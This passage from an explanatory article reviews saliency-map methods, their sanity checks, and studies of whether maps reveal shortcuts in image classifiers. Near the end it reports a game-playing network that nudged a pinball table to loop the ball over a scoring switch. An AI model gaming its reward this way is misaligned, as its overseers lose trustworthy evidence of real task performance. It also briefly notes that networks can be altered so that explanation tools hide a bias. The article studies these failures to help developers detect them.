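| TIMING | 148 | 0.660 | 0.555 | 0.771 |

Occlusion was the strongest post-hoc method overall, with an average score of 0.72 against 0.66 for TIMING and 0.63 for IG, and it used at most half as much compute as IG on the hourly data. On the weather data, both IG and TIMING beat it. Occlusion also loses its compute advantage there, because 21 sensors with eight blocks of readings each require 168 masked passes, compared with 56 for the seven channels of the hourly data. Dynamask, which optimises a mask over 500 forward and backward passes, used the most compute and scored no higher than 0.39 on any of the three datasets.

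Two features of the design favour occlusion. The network switches some of its inputs fully on or off, and gradients cannot pass through these switches, so Zheng and colleagues ran the gradient methods on a softened copy of the network and occlusion on the real one. The fidelity score is also computed by masking readings, which is how occlusion produces its ranking.

A second test in the same study avoids masking in the evaluation. Zheng and colleagues generated artificial series with a planted event that determines the future, and checked how often each method ranked a reading from the event above one outside it. Guessing would be right half the time. When the event was a short pulse, occlusion was right 89 percent of the time, the plain gradient 85 percent and IG 84 percent. When it was a gradual trend, the figures were 65, 60 and 64 percent. Occlusion again did best, but the plain gradient,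 which takes a single backward pass, came within six points of it in every version of the test. IG's 32 steps improved little or not at all on the plain gradient.

Results for images are less favourable to occlusion. In *Does Explainability Transfer?* the gradient and Grad-CAM families took 21 to 40 milliseconds per image, IG took 0.48 seconds and occlusion took 11 seconds, and the slower masking methods brought little practical gain. This may be because sensor data divides naturally into blocks and has a sensible replacement value, such as the average reading, while objects in a photo cross patch boundaries and no colour is a neutral replacement. A developer can't assume that a ranking of methods from one kind of data will hold for another.

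The gap in running time is similar for language models. On a model with 8 billion parameters, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) reports 0.63 seconds per film review for the plain gradient, 6.45 seconds for IG and 45 seconds for a method that blanks out one token at a time.

### What smoothing removes

SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of an input, which makes the map easier to read but changes what it describes. The averaged gradient is exactly the gradient of a smoothed surrogate, whose output is the original network's output averaged over the same noise. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) defines the explanation gap as the squared difference between the gradients of the original network and those of its surrogate, summed over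 the data.

Most methods never build their surrogate explicitly, so nobody can compute this gap directly. As a proxy, Mehrpanah and colleagues measured how much fine detail each map contains, by its average spatial frequency, and how far that differs from the plain gradient map. The plain gradient has no surrogate and so a gap of zero by definition. These are the results for three networks, averaged over 1,000 images:

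| | Small ReLU network | ResNet50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail in the plain gradient map | 0.390 | 0.263 | 0.222 |
| Gap, SmoothGrad | 0.104 | 0.017 | 0.001 |
| Gap, IG | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Gap, Grad-CAM | 0.097 | 0.130 | 0.041 |

SmoothGrad changed the measure by about a quarter in the small network, and Grad-CAM changed it by half in ResNet50. The transformer's maps were already smoother, and SmoothGrad barely changed them.

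Much of the grain in the small network's plain gradient map came from abrupt changes in the network's own output, not from noise in the calculation. When Mehrpanah and colleagues retrained the network with a rounded version of ReLU, which has no sharp corner, the detail in the map fell from 0.390 to 0.202, and SmoothGrad's gap fell from 0.104 to 0.005. A network whose output swings on isolated pixels may have a fault the developer would want to know about, and smoothing would hide it. Retraining with a rounded ReLU gives cleaner maps without a surrogate, but those maps describe a new network instead of the one with the bug.

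The proxy compares how much detail two maps have, not where it is, so IG's small gap doesn't show that its maps agree with the plain gradient's. A gap of zero isn't always desirable either. For the saturated score min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂), the plain gradient has no gap and gives both inputs zero. SmoothGrad with very large noise (a standard deviation of 1) gives each input about 0.24. This is the wrong slope at the original input, but it correctly indicates that larger changes in these inputs affect the score.

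Satkiewicz and colleagues found a similar benefit in image networks, with much less computation. They left the forward pass unchanged and softened the backward pass, so that ReLU units just below zero pass back part of the signal and max-pooling sends some of it to runner-up inputs as well as the largest. On 1,000 ImageNet photos, they measured infidelity, a map's error in predicting how the score changes when random values replace patches of the image. For ResNet50, infidelity was 83 for the plain gradient, 67 for both SmoothGrad and IG, and 6 for the single softened pass. The softened pass took 0.097 seconds for ten images, compared with 0.064 for the plain gradient.

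Replacing patches is a large change, so this test favours methods that capture more than the local slope. The advantage was also less consistent on a transformer, where softened or similarly modified passes improved 13 of 20 comparisons and worsened five. But the result is good evidence that the choice of backward rule can matter more than the number of passes. A developer who prefers a smoothed map can also compute the plain gradient with one more backward pass. Where the two maps disagree about a region, the developer can mask it and run the network again, which takes a single forward pass.

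## Quick checks that a map depends on the model

A saliency method whose maps would look the same for an untrained network can't help anyone debug a trained one. A developer can test for this fault by changing the model and checking whether the map changes. The opposite fault is a map that changes when almost nothing else has, and a developer can test for it by comparing the maps for slightly altered copies of a photo. The table lists the compute each check takes in forward passes per image, counting a gradient map as 3 and IG with 200 steps as 600.

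| Check | Maps per image | Cost, gradient | Cost, IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-initialise the weights in 17 stages | 18 | 54 | 10,800 |
| Re-initialise all the weights at once | 2 | 6 | 1,200 |
| Compute the map for a different class | 2 | 6 | 1,200 |
| Train a second model on shuffled labels | 2, plus a training run | 6 | 1,200 |
| Add slight noise to the photo, ten times | 11 | 33 | 6,600 |

Only the shuffled-label check requires training, and for a large network the training run costs far more than all the maps.

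### Re-initialising the weights

Adebayo and colleagues randomize a network from the output downwards:

1. Compute the trained network's map for one class.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random values like those a network has before training.
3. Compute the map again for the same photo and class, and measure how similar it is to the original.
4. Repeat with the next layer down, leaving the upper layers random, until no trained weights remain.

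A variant randomizes one layer at a time and keeps the rest trained, which shows which layers the map depends on.

Step 3 needs a measure of similarity. Spearman's rank correlation sorts the pixels of each map by score and compares the two orders, giving 1 for the same order and about 0 for unrelated ones. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches at the same position in the two maps, *A* and *B*, and averages over all positions. For one patch it is

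[(2*μ_A* *μ_B* + *C*₁) / (*μ_A*² + *μ_B*² + *C*₁)] × [(2*σ_AB* + *C*₂) / (*σ_A*² + *σ_B*² + *C*₂)],

where *μ* is the mean score in the patch, *σ*² the variance, *σ_AB* the covariance between the two patches, and *C*₁ and *C*₂ small constants. The first factor compares the average scores and the second compares the patterns. Identical patches score 1, and patches with unrelated patterns score close to 0. When Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps with random noise, both the rank correlation and SSIM came out within 0.001 of zero.

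They ran the test on Inception v3, an image classifier, and on smaller networks. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, although measured by SSIM alone, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as similar to the originals as the maps from methods that failed. Guided Backprop, which computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back, was among the methods that failed. In a network that estimates a child's age from bone X-rays, Guided Backprop's maps were virtually indistinguishable whether the weights were trained or entirely random.

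That example may exaggerate the problem. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed that a bug in the 2018 code kept Guided Backprop's maps identical even when the early layers changed. But when they randomized the last layer in their own runs, the maps stayed the same, which still supports the main finding.

Whether IG and input times gradient, the two methods whose maps still showed the junco's outline, pass this check depends on whether the scores keep their signs. With absolute values, the rank correlation with the original map stayed high. With signed values, it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Both methods multiply by the pixel values, which don't depend on the weights, and Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) confirm in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* that this multiplication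 carries the photo's structure into the map. Two of IG's inventors replied that it passes if the test keeps the signs, as Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) recount in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. A developer who uses IG should therefore display positive and negative scores in different colours, because a map of absolute values can look convincing even for a random network.

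In 2020 Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues repeated the test with more methods on a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, to simulate a coding error that resets weights. The maps from Guided Backprop, DeconvNet, DeepTaylor, PatternNet, PatternAttribution and a variant of LRP barely changed after the upper layers were randomized. With any of these methods, a developer could get a normal-looking map from a network whose predictions had become nonsense.

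### Shuffling the labels

For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained the same network design until it predicted more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels correctly. Such a network has memorised its labels and does no better than guessing on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a normally trained network on the same test images. If a method gave the same map for a CT scan whether the network had been trained on real or randomly assigned diagnoses, the method couldn't be explaining how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

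Adebayo and colleagues used small networks and two sets of small greyscale images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. Maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM changed substantially. Guided Backprop still gave positive scores to most of a digit. Maps from IG and input times gradient kept the digit's shape, although many of their scores changed sign. The researchers think an analyst could mistake the IG and input times gradient maps for legitimate ones.

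Since this check mainly tests the method, a developer may be able to rely on a published result instead of training a second network. This is somewhat risky because a method can do well on one model and task and badly on another. Kokhlikyan and colleagues also found that conclusions from images don't carry over directly to text.

### Why some methods barely depend on the upper layers

The methods that failed on VGG-16 all replace the gradient with a modified backward rule. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, analysed Guided Backprop in a small convolutional network with random weights. A filter in such a network responds to a patch of the photo only if the two point in broadly the same direction, so the average of the responding filters looks like the patch. The true gradient adds these filters with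 positive and negative weights from the layer above, which produces noise. Guided Backprop drops the negative weights, so the sum looks like the patch. This happens for every class, because any class has enough positive weights. Nie and colleagues prove that with enough filters the map approaches the input image. In a trained VGG-16, the maps for a photo of a tabby cat hardly changed when they picked another class at random.

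Sixt and colleagues explain a different failure, which affects methods that pass back only positive relevance, such as DeepTaylor and some forms of LRP. An invented network with two units per layer shows how it happens. In every layer, unit 1 passes 0.7 of its relevance to unit 1 in the layer below and 0.3 to unit 2, while unit 2 passes 0.4 to unit 1 and 0.6 to unit 2.

| Layers passed | All relevance starts on unit 1 | All relevance starts on unit 2 |
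|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.52, 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.583, 0.417 | 0.556, 0.444 |
| 5 | 0.572, 0.428 | 0.570, 0.430 |

The two starting points are opposites, as they might be for two different classes, but after five layers the results are almost the same. Each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries, and a long product of such matrices usually approaches a matrix of rank 1. A rank-1 matrix turns every starting vector into a multiple of one fixed vector. The upper layers can then change only the overall scale of the map, and the software removes differences in scale when it rescales the scores for display.

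Negative relevance can prevent this convergence by cancelling positive relevance. DeepLIFT mixes the two and was the only modified method that passed. When Sixt and colleagues removed the mixing, DeepLIFT converged too. The basic LRP rule also avoids the problem, since on ReLU networks it equals input times gradient.

This explanation suggests that computing the map for a different class would be a quicker check than randomizing weights. Sixt and colleagues compared maps for the true class with maps for a random one on 200 photos. SSIM was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. They suspect that few people had noticed the fault because most standard test photos contain only one kind of object.

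The affected methods may still be useful. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that their maps show which input information takes part in the decision, not a score for each input, and notes that the methods have helped detect spurious correlations. Such a map might show that a watermark reaches the upper layers, but it can't show which class the watermark supports.

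### Disputes over the randomization test

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the choice of task confounds the original results. If a photo contains one centred object, a correct map of the trained network highlights that object. A random network responds to edges, so a correct map of it may highlight the object too. The two maps would then look alike even though the method worked correctly.

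To tell the explanations apart, Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which a trained network has to use features that a random one would not. In one task, each image pairs an ImageNet photo from one group of classes, such as an espresso, with a photo from a second group, such as a baboon, and the label depends only on the photo from the first group. They fine-tuned a ResNet18 to about 77 percent accuracy on this task. Guided Backprop and the plain gradient highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but highlighted both photos for a random one. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the original failures may be artefacts of the tasks used, and that the check may be too weak to distinguish between methods.

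Yona and Greenfeld's evidence is mostly example maps, but it refutes the claim that Guided Backprop is independent of the model. It doesn't conflict with Sixt and colleagues' findings, because the networks Yona and Greenfeld compared differed in all their layers, and Guided Backprop could pass by depending on the lower layers alone.

Binder and colleagues criticise how the test measures change. A map of pure noise has zero covariance with any other map, so its SSIM with that map is close to zero and it looks ideally sensitive to the weights. Gradient maps of ReLU networks are noisy, which gives them an advantage over smoother maps regardless of faithfulness.

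They also show that randomizing the top of a network changes less than expected. If one group of units is ten times as active as another of the same size, random weights above them will rarely make the weaker group contribute more. When the stronger group's total contribution is positive, the weaker group's exceeds it only about 3 percent of the time. In ResNet-34, much of the signal also bypasses each layer through skip connections, and after one layer was randomized, the logits still correlated strongly with the originals. A faithful map of such a network should therefore stay partly the same.

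In a masking test on 1,000 ImageNet photos, Binder and colleagues blurred the patches that each method scored highest. Blurring the patches chosen by Guided Backprop and several LRP variants lowered the class score more than blurring those chosen by the gradient, input times gradient or IG. This is weaker support for Guided Backprop than it seems, since a map that only outlined the single object in a photo might also do well. Binder and colleagues recommend using randomization only as a pass-or-fail test, never to rank the methods that pass.

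Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two revised tests. One averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the photo before comparing, which reduces the advantage of noisy methods but multiplies the cost by 50. On VGG-16 it narrowed the largest SSIM gap between methods only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34. The other needs just two maps per photo, one from the trained network and one from a fully random network. It measures the entropy of each map, which is higher when the scores spread more evenly over their range, and reports the relative increase:

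(entropy with random weights − entropy with trained weights) / entropy with trained weights.

A faithful map should become less orderly when the network does, so the result should be positive. This version of the test placed Guided Backprop above the gradient methods, reversing the 2018 order. No method was best on every network, and in some settings a random map ranked above Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad. All ten methods passed in the weakest sense, because their maps changed at least somewhat when the weights did. The original top-down test is still used, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), and it remains informative when a map hardly changes. When maps do change, the differences in score are too unreliable for choosing between methods.

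### Changing the photo slightly

The third check is for stability. A developer adds slight noise to copies of the photo, keeps those that still get the same label with similar confidence, and compares their maps with the original photo's map. The forward pass for each map already gives the label, so testing ten copies requires computing only ten more maps.

Maps can fail this check badly. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) shows that two similar inputs with the same prediction can have very different maps. According to *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019), changes too small to see moved the gradient, DeepLIFT and IG scores onto parts of the photo that no person would consider important. An attacker had searched for these changes. Random noise is a gentler test, so a map that passes it may still be fragile.

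An unstable map isn't necessarily wrong. In the bird photo, the gradient map switches from the bird to the sky as soon as the bird detector's reading falls below the sky detector's, and both maps show the slope correctly. The instability is still a reason not to base a conclusion on one map, and here it also shows that the network uses the sky. Stability doesn't prove that a map is good either, since an edge detector is very stable.

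A related test changes only the pixel encoding. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two digit classifiers that give the same outputs, one taking pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Their gradients are identical. Input times gradient scores a black pixel as zero in the first network, where black is 0, and as minus the gradient in the second, where black is −1. IG maps also differ between the networks if the baseline is all zeros, but they match if the baseline is black in each network's encoding.

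### Which output to differentiate

A map can also depend on something that has no effect on any prediction. Take a network with logits *y_c* and add the same function of the input, *g*(*x*), to all of them. The softmax probability of class *c* becomes

exp(*y_c* + *g*) / Σ_k exp(*y_k* + *g*) = exp(*g*) exp(*y_c*) / [exp(*g*) Σ_k exp(*y_k*)] = exp(*y_c*) / Σ_k exp(*y_k*).

The factor exp(*g*) cancels, so every probability stays the same. The gradient of the logit does not:

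∂(*y_c* + *g*) / ∂*x_i* = ∂*y_c* / ∂*x_i* + ∂*g* / ∂*x_i*.

If *g* is 1,000 times the brightness of one corner pixel, the logit map will probably be brightest in that corner, although the pixel's extra effect on the logits changes no prediction. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that the training loss doesn't change either, so training doesn't favor one *g* over another. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect in an altered VGG19. The alteration strongly distorted heat maps computed from the logits but didn't change those computed from the softmax outputs.

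The softmax output therefore avoids this problem, but its gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident, and *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports that it did not produce good maps. A better default is the difference between two logits, *y_c* − *y_k*, where *k* is the runner-up or the class that the developer expected. The added function also cancels in this difference, the gradient doesn't shrink in the same way, and the map is more specific because it explains why the model favored one label over the other. Using it still takes one forward and one backward pass, and it also works with IG and SmoothGrad.

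The algebra doesn't show how large *g* is in a network that nobody has tampered with. A developer can find out by computing both maps, which takes one more backward pass. If the maps agree, the choice of output doesn't matter for that photo.

Someone who wants to mislead can exploit this freedom. Sixt and colleagues cite researchers who changed Grad-CAM's maps at will by slightly altering the network, and others who built a biased classifier whose bias LIME and SHAP did not reveal. This is a minor worry for developers who trained the network themselves, but when a model comes from an outside supplier, a reassuring map is weak evidence that the model is sound.

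Even without tampering, a useless map can pass most of these checks. A program could ignore the photo and fill the map with random numbers, using the network's weights and the chosen class as the seed. New weights, shuffled labels or a different class would then produce a different map, and slight noise in the photo wouldn't change it. The entropy test would catch this program, because its maps are equally disorderly with any weights, but comparing the maps by rank correlation or SSIM would not. Those comparisons therefore rule out some bad maps, but passing them doesn't show that a map is faithful. A failure can be enough to reject even a map that clearly outlines the bird, because a map that stays the same when the last layer is random can't explain why the network chose one class over another.

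## Which bugs a cheap map reveals, misses or wrongly reports

A map can depend on the model as it should and still not help a developer find the fault. To find out how often maps reveal faults, researchers plant a bug in a network and then compute the maps. In 2020 Adebayo and colleagues tried four bugs: reset weights, a misleading background, wrong training labels, and test images of a kind absent from the training data. Resetting the weights hardly changed the maps from several methods. Of the other three bugs, only the misleading background showed up clearly in the maps.

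Most of the detailed evidence dates from 2019 to 2022 and comes from convolutional networks and early language models. Studies from 2025 and 2026 revisit some of the same questions on newer networks, but nobody seems to have retested the full set of bugs on a current architecture.

### A misleading background

The maps did best on the network that had learned to tell birds from dogs by their backgrounds of sky and bamboo. Adebayo and colleagues computed 15 kinds of map for 190 photos and used SSIM to compare each map with two versions of the correct answer. The strict version is a mask, evenly bright over the background and dark over the animal. The relaxed version is the method's own map of the same background without an animal, with the area where the animal would be blanked out.

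| Method | SSIM with the strict answer | SSIM with the relaxed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| IG | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| SHAP | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| SmoothGrad, squared | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| VarGrad | 0.08 | 0.98 |

All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 on the relaxed version, and the researchers conclude that the maps do identify the background.

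A map can get a high relaxed score while marking very little of the background, because a high score means only that adding the animal hardly changed that part of the map. VarGrad, which uses the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their average, has the highest relaxed score and almost the lowest strict one. Variance and squaring both exaggerate the difference between large and small gradients, so these maps probably concentrate on a few pixels, which lowers their strict score because they are compared with an evenly bright mask. The other 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 on the strict version.

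The comparison also lacks a network that ignores the background. Bamboo has many sharp edges, and a map might mark them whatever the network had learned. Guided Backprop scored about as well as the plain gradient here, although its maps barely depend on a network's upper layers. The background was visible in the maps, but these scores can't establish that it would have been less visible with a network that ignores it.

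### Wrong labels and unfamiliar images

To imitate labelling errors, Adebayo and colleagues flipped the labels of 10 percent of the training images. They compared the map of a mislabelled image with the map of the same image from a network trained on its correct label. The two maps had an SSIM between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so a developer would have little chance of spotting the bad labels from the maps.

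This is expected, because a saliency map shows where the evidence is. If someone has labelled a bird "dog" and the network has learned that label, the evidence for "dog" is still the bird. In a network with two classes and a single output, the score for "dog" is the negative of the score for "bird", so the absolute gradients for the two labels are identical.

Influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects the network's loss, did better in a small trial on 50 images. The researchers ranked the training images by each image's influence on its own loss. To find a given mislabelled image, they had to check 11 percent of the training set on average, compared with about half in random order. They warn that the method needs much more testing.

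The unfamiliar images were small pictures of clothes on a black background. One network had been trained on such pictures. Three others had been trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, and on ImageNet respectively, so they were not suited to classifying clothes. The table compares their maps with those of the suitable network.

| Unsuitable network trained on | Gradient, SSIM | Gradient, rank correlation | IG, SSIM | IG, rank correlation | Guided Backprop, SSIM | Guided Backprop, rank correlation |
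|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.69 | −0.003 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Birds and dogs | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.70 | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| ImageNet | 0.57 | −0.002 | 0.67 | −0.002 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

The gradient and IG maps look fairly similar, but their pixel rankings are unrelated. A shoe stands out from a black background, so most maps show something shaped like a shoe, and a viewer notices that shape even though the ranking of the pixels within it can be completely different. The rank correlation would reveal the problem, but to calculate it a developer needs a second network trained on the right kind of images.

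### How 54 people judged the faulty models

A map is useful only if somebody draws the right conclusion from it. For the same study, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 54 people through a university mailing list, more than 80 percent of whom reported some experience with machine learning. Each person played a quality tester at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photos of four dog breeds at a time, with the network's labels and maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether the model was ready for customers. These are the median ratings for three of the conditions:

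| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Each breed on its own planted background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Random training labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants also rejected a network with a reset top layer and a normal network tested on breeds outside its training data. When they rejected these networks or the one with random labels, they mainly cited the wrong breed predictions and rarely mentioned the maps.

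The planted backgrounds were a harder case. The test photos had the same backgrounds as the training photos, so the predicted breeds should have been right. Here the maps seem to have helped somewhat. Most participants said that the map did not highlight the part of the image they expected, and with the gradient and SmoothGrad the median rating fell from 4 to 2. But some of them recommended the model anyway, and with IG the faulty network had a slightly higher average rating than the normal one, 3.05 against 2.81.

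No group rated the networks without maps, so it is hard to say how much the maps contributed. The researchers also point out that people know what dogs look like. With images such as X-rays, most people couldn't tell a right answer from a wrong one. They might then rely more on the maps, but it is unclear whether that would help.

### Known shortcuts, unknown shortcuts and false alarms

Unlike the researchers who planted the sky and bamboo, a developer with a newly trained model usually doesn't know what to look for in the maps. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) set out to measure how much difference this makes. Their three tasks were estimating an age category from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis in a knee X-ray, and naming a dog's breed. In each task they added one of three shortcuts (a hospital's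 text tag, a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background) to the training images of a single class.

To confirm that a network had picked up shortcut *s* for class *c*, they calculated its spurious score:

P(label of *x* with *s* added is *c*, given that the label of *x* is not *c*).

Suppose a network gives 200 hand X-rays some label other than "pre-puberty", and 180 of them switch to "pre-puberty" when the tag is added. The score is 180/200, or 0.9. The researchers called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the shortcuts, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three shortcuts and every class. The score takes two forward passes per image, which is less computation than a gradient map requires. A developer who already suspects a particular tag can therefore test for it without computing any maps.

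Adebayo and colleagues then compared maps by SSIM in four ways:

- **Known shortcut:** the spurious network's map of a tagged image against a mask that marks only the tag. A high value is good.
- **Unknown shortcut:** the spurious network's map of an untagged image against the normal network's map of the same image. A high value is bad, because the faulty network's maps then look ordinary.
- **False alarm, between networks:** the same comparison for a tagged image. A high value means that the map looks much the same whether or not the network relies on the tag.
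- **False alarm, tag mask:** the normal network's map of a tagged image against the mask. A high value means that the map marks a tag the network ignores.

As a rough guide, they read an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. These are the results for the tag, averaged over five training runs:

| Task | Method | Known shortcut | Unknown shortcut | False alarm, between networks | False alarm, tag mask |
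|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Hand | SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Hand | IG | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Hand | Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Knee | Gradient | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Knee | SmoothGrad | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Knee | IG | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Knee | Guided Backprop | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
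| Dogs | Gradient | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Dogs | SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Dogs | IG | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Dogs | Guided Backprop | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

When the network relied on the tag and the image contained it, the maps marked the tag, with scores from 0.47 to 0.88. Results for the stripes were similar. The researchers conclude that a map can confirm a visible shortcut if the developer knows what the shortcut is, chooses images that contain it, and computes the map for the class the shortcut is tied to.

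The last column makes this much less reassuring. On the dog photos, the gradient map matched the tag mask better when the network ignored the tag (0.76) than when it relied on it (0.71). The largest gap in the right direction in the table was for IG on hands, which scored 0.67 when the network relied on the tag and 0.46 when it ignored it. A developer who sees the tag highlighted on a map could spend days removing tags from the training data to fix a fault that the network doesn't have.

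The measure may explain part of this. Two completely dark patches have an SSIM of 1, and a mask for a small tag is dark almost everywhere, so a mostly dark map gets a good score even if it misses the tag. That would inflate the known-shortcut scores as well as the false alarms, so it doesn't strengthen the case for the maps. The spurious score does separate the two kinds of network, but partly by definition, since the researchers used it to sort them.

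*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026), a study of transformers that read chest X-rays, found a similar gap between what a model attends to and what it relies on. An attention head is a component that controls how much information each patch of the image passes to the others. The paper reports one head that attended to annotation text in 62 percent of the images, and similar heads in two other transformers. But switching that head off made no statistically significant difference to the output (*p* = 0.34), and neither did switching off all three such heads (*p* = 0.53). The paper's explanation is that the annotation signal is spread too widely through the network for switching off these heads to remove it. The diagnosis may also hardly depend on the annotations. Attention weights are not a saliency map, but in both cases the only good evidence that the model relies on the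 text would be a change in the diagnosis when someone covers it.

The methods clearly failed on the blurred background, with known-shortcut scores of only 0.13 to 0.35 even when the network relied on the blur. The size of the background can't be the whole reason, because most methods had scored 0.44 or more on the planted sky and bamboo. Even a perfect map of this network would be hard to interpret, because it would show that the background mattered but not that the blur was the reason.

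Medical images may contain many shortcuts of this kind. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites evidence that networks can predict a patient's race from several types of medical image in which experts see no sign of it. If a diagnostic model used such a signal, a radiologist could look at a correct heat map and still not recognise the signal.

### Maps that differ, with nothing to compare them to

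The unknown-shortcut column doesn't fit Adebayo and colleagues' conclusion that the methods fail to indicate an unknown shortcut. For the gradient, SmoothGrad and IG, the similarity between the spurious and normal networks' maps of an untagged X-ray was only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak or barely above weak by the researchers' own guide, so the maps did differ.

They are probably right about the developer's situation, although these numbers are weak evidence. To notice that a map differs from a normal network's, a developer needs a normal network to compare against, and training one requires knowing which shortcut to remove. With only the faulty network, the developer sees a map of a hand with some bright patches and has no reason to think it odd.

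Comparing with a normal network might not be enough either. Two networks that differ only in their random starting weights can also produce different maps, and the study doesn't report how similar the maps of two normal networks are. If that similarity is also about 0.4, the difference between the spurious and normal networks' maps gives no information about the tag. A developer with data from a second hospital could train another network for comparison, but its maps would differ because of the starting weights as well as any real differences between the hospitals' patients and scanners.

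Guided Backprop does worse. Its maps had a similarity of 0.64 to 0.75, so even a developer with a normal network for comparison would see little difference. Yet it was the best method at marking a known tag, so a test that only measures whether a method finds planted tags would rank the least suitable method first.

### What 200 people did with and without a warning

Adebayo and colleagues ran a second rating study, with 200 participants, that improved on the first in two ways. They told only one group that the model might rely on spurious signals, and they added a condition that showed the model's predictions without an explanation. The other conditions showed SmoothGrad maps, a ranking of the most influential training images, or TCAV results. To use TCAV, a person collects example images of a concept, such as a hospital tag, and the method calculates how strongly that concept affects the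 model's prediction of a class. The table gives the median ratings on the same scale from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Normal model, not warned | Spurious model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Spurious model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who had been warned and used TCAV clearly rejected the spurious model. This may be because TCAV scores a named concept, whereas someone reading a heat map has to recognise the tag and then decide that it shouldn't matter.

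The maps helped a little. With SmoothGrad, the median rating for the spurious model was 3, compared with 4 for people who saw only predictions. But a rating of 3 means undecided, and the warning did not lower it. About half of the participants had little or no familiarity with machine learning, and only 51 were researchers or practitioners in the field, so experienced developers might do better.

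### Shortcuts that maps did uncover

Developers have also found real shortcuts with saliency maps, including some that nobody had suspected. The best-known example is in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which compared two classifiers on a standard collection of 9,963 photos. One was a neural network, and the other was an older design based on Fisher vectors, which are statistical summaries of small image features. Both recognised horses very well. The LRP maps of the neural network marked the horse and rider, but those of the older classifier were brightest in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photos carried a source tag.

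The researchers then tested the suspicion by editing photos. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's "horse" score and left the neural network's almost unchanged. Adding the tag to a photo of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's label from "car" to "horse". The map had shown the researchers where to cut, and the edits confirmed that the older classifier relied on the tag.

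This discovery shows that people can use a map to find an unknown shortcut, so the pessimistic results of the 2022 study shouldn't be generalized to every case. However, the researchers who made the discovery could compare two classifiers' maps of the same photo, which the participants in that study could not. The contrast was obvious because one map highlighted the horse and the other highlighted the corner.

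Another network played a pinball video game. After long training, its maps concentrated on a few high-scoring switches and no longer marked the flippers. When Lapuschkin and colleagues watched the games, they saw the network nudging the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a switch forever. The useful clue was the absence of the flippers from the maps, which a viewer could notice only by knowing how people play pinball.

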